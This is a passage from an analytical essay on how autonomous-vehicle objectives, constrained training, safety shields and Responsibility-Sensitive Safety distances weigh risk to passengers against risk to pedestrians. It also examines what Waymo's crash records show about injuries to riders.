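This is about ten times the chance of serious injury that NHTSA's frontal curve gives for the car that hits a pedestrian. Li and Okhrin also list only one set of coefficients, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues fitted pedestrians and cyclists separately. A formula for people in vehicles would underestimate the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, who have no seat belt, airbag or crumple zone.

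The scores can still show which policy has more dangerous encounters by the model's measure, but not how many people would be hurt. Serious injuries are far too rare for 75 short scenarios to reveal a difference between the policies.

### Should a car favour its passengers?

One argument for giving occupants priority is that the car acts on their behalf. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a passenger may see the car as standing in for her in traffic and expect it to care about her and her family. They treat this as one consideration among several, so it would not entitle the car to ignore everyone else.

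Another argument is that giving occupants priority could save more lives overall. *All things equal*, a study of how experts reason about these dilemmas, describes the reasoning that people are more likely to buy cars that protect them, and that more automated cars would mean fewer deaths. Suppose human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year per million cars, automated cars that favour their occupants cause 20, and impartial ones cause 18. If half of all drivers would switch to cars that favour occupants but only 30% would switch to impartial ones, there would be 60 deaths a year per million cars with occupant priority and about 75 without it.

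The argument depends on that gap in sales. If half of all drivers switched in either case, the impartial cars would cause slightly fewer deaths. The argument is also weaker for robotaxis, because passengers don't buy the car and may never learn its objective. If a car killed a pedestrian to protect its passenger, public anger might also delay adoption.

The case for giving passengers and pedestrians equal weight is that an injury is just as bad for either. Most people are also sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so an objective that minimises total injuries would lower their overall risk. This second argument is less convincing for pedestrians who never use a robotaxi.

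Supporters of equal treatment also disagree about whether to add risks together. Suppose the car must expose either its one passenger to a 50% risk of death or five pedestrians to a 30% risk each. An objective that minimises total risk would protect the pedestrians, because their risks add up to 1.5 expected deaths, compared with 0.5 for the passenger. Evans and colleagues have the car act on the strongest single claim instead of adding up different people's claims. If the strength of a claim depended only on risk, the car would protect the passenger.

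Pedestrians and cyclists may deserve special protection because they bring so little danger to the road, get nothing from the passenger's trip and never agreed to its risks. But an objective based on injuries already protects them to a large extent, because a collision with a car changes their velocity much more than the car's. Giving their injuries extra weight can change the car's decision drastically. In the example of the pedestrian and the lorry, equal weight favoured swerving only if the chance of hitting the lorry was below 62%. If the pedestrian's injuries counted double, swerving would be better even if the car were certain to hit the lorry.

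### What people endorse and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People were less enthusiastic about owning such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that minimise casualties but prefer a protective one for themselves. Regulation might not solve it, since the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without a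 law requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

Later results are less clear-cut. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China. About 42% would buy a car that always protected its owner, and 44% would buy one that saved the most lives. But 77% would buy a car that put the passenger first in any conflict with pedestrians and saved the larger number when only pedestrians were in danger. When a passenger's life is at stake, this third car does the same thing as the owner-protecting car, yet nearly twice as many people would buy it. The description of the car therefore seems to matter as much as what the car does. However, Sui presented the options in a fixed order, with the most popular one last, which may have influenced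 the answers.

These surveys mostly asked about certain death, but a real car would have to compare probabilities. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car that could hit either a wall or five pedestrians. Participants chose the wall more often when the driver's risk of serious injury was low and the pedestrians' risk was high. Another group specified how high each pedestrian's risk had to be before the car should hit the wall. On average, they set this threshold somewhat below the driver's risk. This is consistent with giving some weight to the number of people at risk, although someone minimising expected injuries would set the threshold at one-fifth of the driver's risk.

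Many people may not want the car to make such calculations at all. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a survey in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not that produced the best outcome.

In some automated cars, the person in the driver's seat can overrule the software. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, asked 500 South Korean students what they would do if a crash were unavoidable. If the car was about to sacrifice them, 88.2% said they would take over, compared with 59.4% if it was about to sacrifice a group of pedestrians. A robotaxi passenger usually can't take over, so the company's objective determines who bears the risk.

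### What the law says about weighing lives

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 forbids putting a self-driving car's occupants above other people, which rules out an objective that counts only occupants' injuries. When a danger to human life is unavoidable, the regulation also forbids the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics. It doesn't clearly forbid giving extra weight to people outside the car.

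Germany had reached a similar position in 2017, when a government-appointed ethics commission prohibited any distinction based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Evans and colleagues read this as allowing little more than general categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which favours a bystander over the passengers.

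In 2021 German legislators added rules for self-driving cars to the Road Traffic Act because, according to the government's bill, there were no harmonised international ones. Section 1e requires a system that avoids and reduces damage, gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. An objective that measures all harm in money might conflict with the priority on human life if enough property damage could outweigh a danger to someone's life.

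These rules also prohibit some choices that the public favours. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that participants in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected millions of decisions, preferred to spare the young. A car in Germany or the EU is not allowed to act on that preference.

It is less clear whether a car may use age to predict injuries, as Wang and colleagues' network does. If the car must hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old at the same speed, the older person is more likely to die. A car that minimises expected deaths would therefore hit the younger one, even though its objective contains no preference for either. That looks like the kind of distinction the law forbids. But if the only person in danger is an elderly passenger, and the car is choosing between two ways of hitting a wall, the ban may not apply, because the car isn't choosing between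 lives.

The law is also unclear about whether the number of people at risk should matter. An objective that adds up everyone's risk gives more weight to a taxi with four passengers than to one with a single passenger. The German commission distinguished between reducing injuries in general and trading off particular victims against one another. That distinction makes sense for a rule that engineers write in advance, but it is hard to apply to a planner that recalculates each person's risk several times a second and then distributes that risk among them.

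## Can constraints and safety shields turn an objective into a guarantee?

When an objective combines risk and progress in a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh some risk, whoever bears it. Engineers can prevent this with constrained reinforcement learning, which limits danger while the policy trains, or with a safety shield, which overrides dangerous actions while the car drives. Both come closer to a guarantee than a weighted sum does, but they rest on assumptions that can fail in an emergency.

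### A limit on average cost

Among all the policies whose expected safety cost stays within a limit, constrained training looks for the one with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of a drive and *d* is the limit on that cost. The cost might count collisions, or the seconds spent too close to another vehicle. Like a rulebook, the limit stops progress from making up for danger, but only once the expected cost exceeds *d*.

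Many training programs enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it, and η sets how fast the weight changes. The designer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight, which the designer would have to guess in an ordinary weighted sum.

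Suppose a car gets 1 penalty point for each second it spends too close to another vehicle and 100 for a crash, and the limit is an average of 0.1 points per trip. Training can produce any of three policies.

| Policy | What goes wrong | Average cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Too close for half a second on every trip | 0.5 | 110 |
| Near misses | Too close for one second on 1 trip in 10 | 0.1 | 98 |
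| Rare crashes | Crashes on 1 trip in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

If λ starts at zero, the hurried policy scores best. It exceeds the limit by 0.4, so with η = 10, λ rises by 4 each round. After seven rounds λ is 28, the hurried policy's score has dropped to 98.8, and training switches to the policy with rare crashes. That policy meets the limit exactly, so λ stops rising. It crashes 1,000 times over a million trips. The policy with near misses never crashes, but no value of λ would make it score higher than the policy with rare crashes, because the two have the same average cost.

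Assigning more points to each crash would help. At 10,000 points per crash, only policies that crashed on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000 could meet the limit. The designer could also limit the average points for the worst 0.1% of trips, a measure known as conditional value at risk. That average would be 1 for the policy with near misses and 100 for the one with rare crashes. But the training program has to estimate these figures from simulated trips, and crashes may be too rare for reliable estimates.

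Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make better use of rare events. They started from constrained policy optimisation, which looks for updates that raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. The standard version learns only from recent driving, so a policy may get worse at handling situations that haven't come up for a while. Zhao and colleagues stored older drives and reweighted them to suit the current policy. They also defined a safety zone that extends as far behind the car as in front, so it covers the traffic behind, which NAVSIM's collision score largely leaves out.

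Their policy had no collisions in simulated highway driving. The other vehicles made random but reasonable lane changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle reckless drivers. Also, a policy that completes 1,000 independent trips without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as about 1 in 330 trips, at 95% confidence.

A policy may also fail to meet its limit at all, as Li and Okhrin found when they left out the extra training on risky moments. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) point out in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* that several "safe" learning methods still had collisions after training, and they call such methods only approximately safe.

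### Proving things about the reward

Besides the model checking described earlier, which looks for cases where comfort and progress make up for unsafe driving, Gu checks that each penalty in a reward applies in the right circumstances. For example, the comfort score should fall when the car accelerates or turns at more than 80% of its maximum, but only if the car is safe and making progress, so braking hard when too close to an obstacle loses no comfort points.

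These checks exposed a mistake in Gu's own weights, which let points for progress exceed the penalty for unsafe situations. Each check took less than 20 seconds on a laptop, far less time than training a policy and watching it fail. A separate check, which took under three seconds, established whether any safe path to the destination existed. If the car is boxed in and no safe path exists, no reward can train the policy to escape.

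The reward built as a state machine also made learning faster. Training took about 15 seconds and 20 simulated drives, compared with 311 seconds and 500 drives for a reward written as an ordinary formula. But Gu tested only one left turn, and a proof about the reward doesn't cover the policy. The proof can show that crashing never increases the reward, but the policy may still crash because it hasn't learned how to avoid crashing.

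### How a shield works

A shield checks the policy's actions on the road, so it doesn't depend on how well training went. Aksjonov and Kyrki's version handles a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. A neural network chooses how far to press the accelerator, while a simple braking controller runs alongside it. A fixed rule calculates from the two cars' positions and speeds whether they would collide where their paths cross. If they would, the rule overrides the network and applies the brakes.

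The same rule operates during training, and the network is penalised whenever its driving triggers the brakes. Without this penalty, the network could learn to drive towards danger and rely on the shield to brake. The rule ignores traffic behind the car, so it would brake just as hard with a lorry following closely.

Other shields look further ahead. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built one to protect pedestrians in a car park.

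1. Before the car drives, engineers build a simplified model of the car and a pedestrian. It gives the probability of each position and speed a moment later, depending on how the car uses its pedals.
2. They specify which combinations of positions count as a collision.
3. A model checker calculates, for every situation and every pedal action, the best chance of avoiding a collision over a set number of steps.
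4. It produces a table of the actions that are safe enough, with a replacement for each one that isn't.
5. On the road, the shield matches the sensor readings to the nearest situation in the table. It lets the policy's action through or substitutes the replacement.

An action *a* in situation *s* is safe enough if

$$P_{avoid}(s,a)\ge\theta\,P_{avoid}(s)$$

where the right-hand side is the best available chance of avoiding a collision, multiplied by a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.95. If the best action has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield will allow any action with a chance of at least 94%, which could mean a 6% risk of hitting someone. If the best chance is only 40%, it will allow an action with a 38% chance. The shield therefore always has something to allow, but "safe" means close to the best option, however bad that is. The allowance can also add up. A policy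 that used all of it ten times in a row could reduce its chance of avoiding a collision to about 60% of what it might have been.

Cano Córdoba also tested a stricter shield, which treats other road users as opponents in a game. It allows an action only if the car can still avoid a collision whatever they do within stated limits. It can also account for delayed sensor data by considering everywhere the others might have moved since. The shield prevented every collision in simulations of an intersection, though it braked earlier and more often as the delay grew. Computing the shield's table took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

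Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined when the world departs from its model. In a test with pedestrians, the model assumed that they moved no more than one metre in half a second, or about 7 km/h, which is slower than a running child.

The car park shield has a similar gap, because it handles each pedestrian separately and then looks for an action that is safe for all of them. If one pedestrian can be avoided only by braking and another only by accelerating, no action is safe for both. This never happened in the tests, where hard braking from low speed was nearly always safe. On a faster road, a pedestrian ahead and a lorry behind could create the same conflict.

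### A shield compared with emergency braking

Cano Córdoba compared the car park shield with automatic emergency braking, which acts when the time to collision gets too short. The car drove through 20 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, with either system alone or with both.

| Average | Emergency braking only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that emergency braking was active | 19% | 8% | – |
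| Use of the brake pedal, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |

The shield acted earlier, so it could slow the car more gently. Gentler braking is more comfortable and may also keep passengers closer to their normal position if a crash follows. Using both systems increased braking, which suggests that together they were too cautious.

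The comparison doesn't show which system prevents more injuries. Cano Córdoba designed every scene so that the car would hit someone unless a safety system stepped in, but didn't report collision counts. The spread in jerk between scenes, 0.65 to 0.86 m/s³, was also larger than the differences between the systems.

### A safe following distance

On faster roads, the best-known formal rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter and a proper response when the distance becomes too short. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

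$$d_{min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$, the hardest it can. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

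Suppose a robotaxi follows another car, both at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). If ρ is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², $b_r$ is 6 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s², the safe distance is

$$15+0.25+80.1-56.3\approx 39\text{ metres}$$

The theorem shows that a car that keeps these distances and responds properly will not cause a crash, as long as the assumptions hold. In this example, the taxi will always stop behind where the car in front stops. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

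### When the assumptions fail

The table shows what happens to the taxi when the car 39 metres ahead brakes or stops suddenly. The taxi holds its speed until it responds.

| What happens | Result for the taxi |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | Stops about 5 m short |
| The sensors detect the braking half a second late | Hits the front car at 39 km/h |
| Worn tyres on a wet road limit the taxi's braking to 4 m/s² | Hits the front car at 58 km/h |
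| The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | Hits the front car at 89 km/h |

The last case breaks the assumption that the front car slows at no more than 8 m/s². A collision can stop a car more abruptly than any brakes could. The taxi could have kept the correct distance and responded properly throughout.

Low friction causes less trouble when it affects both cars equally. If ice limits both to 3 m/s², the formula gives a distance of only 25 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. But for a stationary obstacle, the same formula gives 95 metres on a dry road and 175 on ice. If the sensors can detect a stopped lorry from 120 metres away, the taxi can stop in time on a dry road but not on ice.

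Passengers can also be hurt when every assumption about the taxi holds, because the duty to keep a safe distance falls on the driver behind. Suppose the taxi brakes at 6 m/s² for the car in front, and a lorry ten times its weight is 15 metres behind it at the same speed. If the lorry driver responds after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry hits the taxi at a closing speed of 28 km/h, and the taxi's delta-v is about 25 km/h. The theorem still holds, since the taxi didn't cause the crash. Mobileye's rules also require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car will find a way.

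Errors in perception undermine shields as well as following distances. Gu built a shield for the left turn, then deliberately made the car's sensing coarse by rounding measurements to one decimal place and taking readings at long intervals. In some of the 100 simulated drives, the car came closer to an obstacle than the shield was meant to allow. The shield had approved each action based on its own data, but the car had moved too close between readings. With finer measurements and shorter intervals, this did not happen in another 100 drives.

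### Braking that depends on where it started

The RSS formula assumes that a car at a given speed always needs the same distance to stop. This is true of a car that brakes at a constant 6 m/s². From 30 m/s, it needs 75 metres. After the first 12 metres, it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and needs another 63 metres, the same distance it would have needed if it had started braking at that speed.

With many autopilots, a car that can brake safely from one state may not be able to do so from a later state on the same braking curve. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in seven of the eight openly available autopilots it tested in simulation. Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu develops, needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had already been braking from 30. Autoware, an open-source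 system, needed 22.1 metres more.

A tester who had watched Apollo stop from 30 m/s would therefore underestimate its stopping distance from 27.5 m/s by 26 metres. A car braking steadily at 6 m/s² is still travelling at about 64 km/h when it is 26 metres from stopping, so an error of that size can turn a near miss into a serious crash.

All eight autopilots were also inconsistent when accelerating. In one test, the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot started at 5 metres per second, 11 metres before the point where its path crossed another vehicle's, and got across safely. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second. When Li and colleagues started the test from that position and speed, with the other vehicle in the same place as before, the car accelerated less and the two collided.

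Five of the eight also failed some situations despite passing harder ones of the same kind. Engineers usually test the hardest cases and assume that a system that passes them can handle easier ones, so this inconsistency weakens the evidence from any list of tests. The results come from open systems, and commercial robotaxis may be more consistent.

Li and colleagues suggest computing each step of a manoeuvre from the current state alone, which would make braking consistent. This is a reason to give the shield its own simple braking rule rather than leave braking to the policy. Its calculated stopping distance would then be reliable, provided the brakes and the road surface were as expected.

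Li and colleagues also want tests to include only situations that the car could handle if other road users obeyed the law. They would not count it as an autopilot failure if another driver ran a stop sign and hit the car. Like NAVSIM's fault rule, this leaves out some crashes that injure passengers.

### From failure rates to accidents

Even a very reliable policy will have some accidents if it meets enough hazards. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated how many in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Their model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 54 km/h, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another. In the model, an accident can happen only in the four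 states with a hazard.

In one set of calculations, perception was perfect and only the policy could fail. The policy's failure rate already included the effect of any safety monitor, such as a shield. In the worst case, with a failure rate of 0.00001 in all four hazardous states, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was 1.2% and the chance of a minor one was just over 2%, for a total above 3%. With a failure rate of 0.000001, the total was well below 1%.

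For a fleet of 1,000 cars, the worst case means about 12 serious accidents and a little over 20 minor ones in roughly a year of non-stop driving. Popov and colleagues consider this poor safety. But at the average speed they suggest, 60 km/h, it is about one accident per 17 million km, roughly 20 times the average distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the model leaves out accidents that even a perfect automated car could not avoid. The lorry that hits a waiting taxi is probably one of these, so the passengers' total risk would be higher than 3%.

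The model also counts every accident above 54 km/h as serious and every slower one as minor, regardless of delta-v. The failure rates are assumptions, which Popov and colleagues varied to see how much they affected the results. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how reliable a policy and its shield need to be than of how often real robotaxis will crash.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

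Popov and colleagues write that "no concept guarantees freedom from accidents". Supporters of formal methods can accept this and still argue that a conditional guarantee removes whole classes of failure. A shield that enforces a safe following distance does so even if the reward had a loophole that favoured tailgating or the situation is new to the neural network. Aksjonov and Kyrki make this case for their own system, arguing that the network can remain a black box because the braking controller takes over when the network's choice is unsafe.

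A proof also covers every combination of speed and distance within its assumptions, including those no one has tested. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating safety through ordinary driving alone would take more than 11 billion miles (about 18 billion km). Engineers can check an assumption about braking in an afternoon on a test track, and again whenever the tyres or brakes change. After a crash, investigators can ask which assumption failed, but this is harder with a neural network trained only to maximise a score.

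The hazard model offers some support for this argument. In another set of calculations, perception initially missed 1 hazard in 10,000, and the policy could fail only when it learned of a hazard late. The policy's failure rate in those cases was 0.001, 100 times higher than before, but the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours was still only around 0.01% for each kind, because perception and the policy both had to fail on the same hazard.

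A shield provides this benefit only if it fails at different times from the policy. Suppose the policy mishandles 1 hazard in 10,000 and the shield misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on 1 hazard in 10 million. But if they share a camera that misses 1 hazard in 100,000, they will fail together at least 100 times as often. A shield with its own radar would be less prone to shared failures than one that relies on the policy's picture of the road, though heavy rain might affect both the radar and the camera.

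Engineers can also make the assumptions more pessimistic. If the taxi allows for braking at only 4 m/s² on every road, its following distance at 108 km/h grows from 39 metres to 79, and it would have avoided the crash on worn tyres. In busy traffic, though, other drivers will pull into a gap of that size, and each time the taxi has to slow down to restore the distance, which may surprise the driver behind.

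## What do crash records show about the people inside?

Records of real crashes include the failures that a formal guarantee assumes won't happen, so they are better evidence of what happens to passengers, as long as they show who got hurt.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for average human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

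| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in the Waymo (or the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The result for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval for that reduction is narrower, at 79% to 85%.

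The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and is one of Waymo's own safety publications. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper in the series, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The estimate has therefore hardly changed as the mileage has grown, although the papers share a method and would share its flaws. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash lists behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

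Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. But these are liability claims, which people make against whoever they blame for the crash. If a lorry hit a stationary Waymo taxi, the taxi's passengers would normally claim against the lorry driver, so their injuries might not appear in these figures.

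### Who the human drivers are

Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people often don't call the police after a small crash. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are in those two comparisons.

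The benchmark also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow.

An 82% reduction compared with the average driver doesn't show that the cars meet the stricter standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo would need to know how many miles sober, attentive people drive to compute their crash rate, and that figure isn't readily available.

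### Separating riders from everyone else

The injury figures above mix passengers with everyone else. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, because a measure that focused on its own passengers could miss harm to people outside. Federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured at each level of severity, so nobody can use them to compute an injury rate for passengers.

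Airbag deployments in the Waymo itself are the closest substitute for a count of injuries to the people inside. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so trips without passengers don't distort the count. In the four cities with figures for both the Waymo and any vehicle in the crash, the published rates imply that an airbag went off in at least one vehicle in about 78 Waymo crashes, and in the Waymo itself in about 13 of those. Average human drivers would have had about 412 crashes in which any airbag went off, including about 286 in which one went off in their own car. Of the crashes in which any airbag went off, the driver's own car was therefore affected in about 70% of the human drivers' crashes, and the Waymo itself in about 17% of Waymo's.

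An impact from behind rarely sets off the front airbags of the car that is hit, though it may well set off those of the car that hits it. If many of the 78 crashes were of this kind, the airbag measure would miss some of the impacts that hurt riders, and the result may be less favourable to passengers than it looks.

Delta-v would be more informative. Waymo estimates it from its sensor data and reports that neither vehicle's delta-v reached 1 mph in 41% of its crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo says there is no reliable figure for human drivers to compare this with. The share of crashes below 1 mph also doesn't show how violent the worst ones were.

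### Miles with nobody aboard

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi often drives empty between customers or to a charging depot. If a fleet has *r* rider-injury crashes per mile and a share *e* of its miles is empty, the rate that matters to a rider is

$$r_{occupied}=\frac{r}{1-e}$$

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 40 million of them empty, and has 30 crashes that injure a passenger, or 0.30 per million miles. If human drivers have 0.40 crashes per million miles that injure someone in their own car, the fleet looks 25% safer. But over the 60 million miles with a passenger aboard, the fleet's rate is 0.50, which is 25% worse than the human rate.

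Waymo argues that empty cars are unlikely to explain its results on their own, since an empty car can still injure people outside it and the airbag figures show a similar improvement. A deliberately pessimistic calculation supports this. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, all of its injury crashes hurt a rider, and only half of the human drivers' injury crashes hurt someone in their own car, Waymo's rate per occupied mile would be 1.34, compared with 1.89 for human drivers.

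### Struck while standing still

The improvement varies greatly with the type of crash. The table shows the main types of crash in which someone was injured, with the numbers for human drivers scaled to the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
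| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that a type of crash can make up a larger share of the total without becoming more common, if other types fall by more. Waymo's counts don't separate the crashes in which its car ran into someone from those in which another driver ran into it. But a careful driving policy can prevent nearly all of the first kind and only some of the second, which would fit the smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes.

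Individual crash reports show who hit whom. Since June 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that need human supervision. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Atlanta in September 2026. At 3:46 a.m., a Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury.

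This crash resembles the recurring example of the lorry and the waiting taxi, with a car in place of the lorry. Unlike NAVSIM's collision score, Waymo's injury figures include such crashes, because they cover crashes regardless of who was at fault. The injury in this report is alleged, not medically diagnosed, and one case can't show how often riders get hurt this way.

Regulators have begun to sort crash reports by what the car was doing, such as whether it was stopped or turning. Two NHTSA papers, Wiacek's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026) and Espeland's *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation human factors concerns L2 L5* (2026), analyse 1,493 crashes in which an automated system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Espeland's cases run from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland states that the results are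 descriptive and are not claims about safety. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA in April 2026 that NHTSA's crash-reporting order was the only national requirement to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks approval to collect the reports for three more years.

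### Why Tesla's figures and others don't compare

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the miles driven for the same cars on the same kind of road. The federal order provides crash data, but the mileage has to come from the company. David Zuby, an IIHS researcher, praised Waymo for publishing both and hoped other developers would do the same.

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Crashes that the driver prevents by braking don't appear in the figures, so they measure the driver and the software together and can't show what would happen to a passenger in the same car with no one supervising. Comparisons with Waymo also need to account for road type, because Waymo's benchmark excludes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

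Smaller fleets have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers. If a company's cars had three injury crashes in 2 million miles, they would look 60% safer than average human drivers in Waymo's cities, who would have had about 7.5 over the same distance. But with only three crashes, the 95% interval for the number of injury crashes expected from the company's cars over that distance extends to almost nine, so they may be no safer than human drivers.

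Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can also distort a comparison. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so comparing their rate with the 1.9 makes a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about 75% more dangerous.

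### How many miles without a death?

Even Waymo's mileage says little about the risk of death. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is $e^{-rN}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

$$r=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The American average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, the company would need

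$$N=\frac{3}{1.2\times 10^{-8}}=250\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Waymo has driven slightly more than that, but the rule only works if nobody has died, and Waymo's published category of serious injuries also includes deaths. After one death the requirement rises to about 395 million miles, and after two to about 525 million. The company says that it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

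A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet five times as safe as the average would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles.

Showing that the cars protect their passengers better than human drivers do would take even more miles. If 60% of road deaths are people inside cars, the human rate to beat is 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate would take about 417 million miles with someone aboard and no rider killed. If the fleet drove empty for 40% of its miles, it would have to drive nearly 700 million miles in total. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, that would take more than six years, during which the software would change many times.

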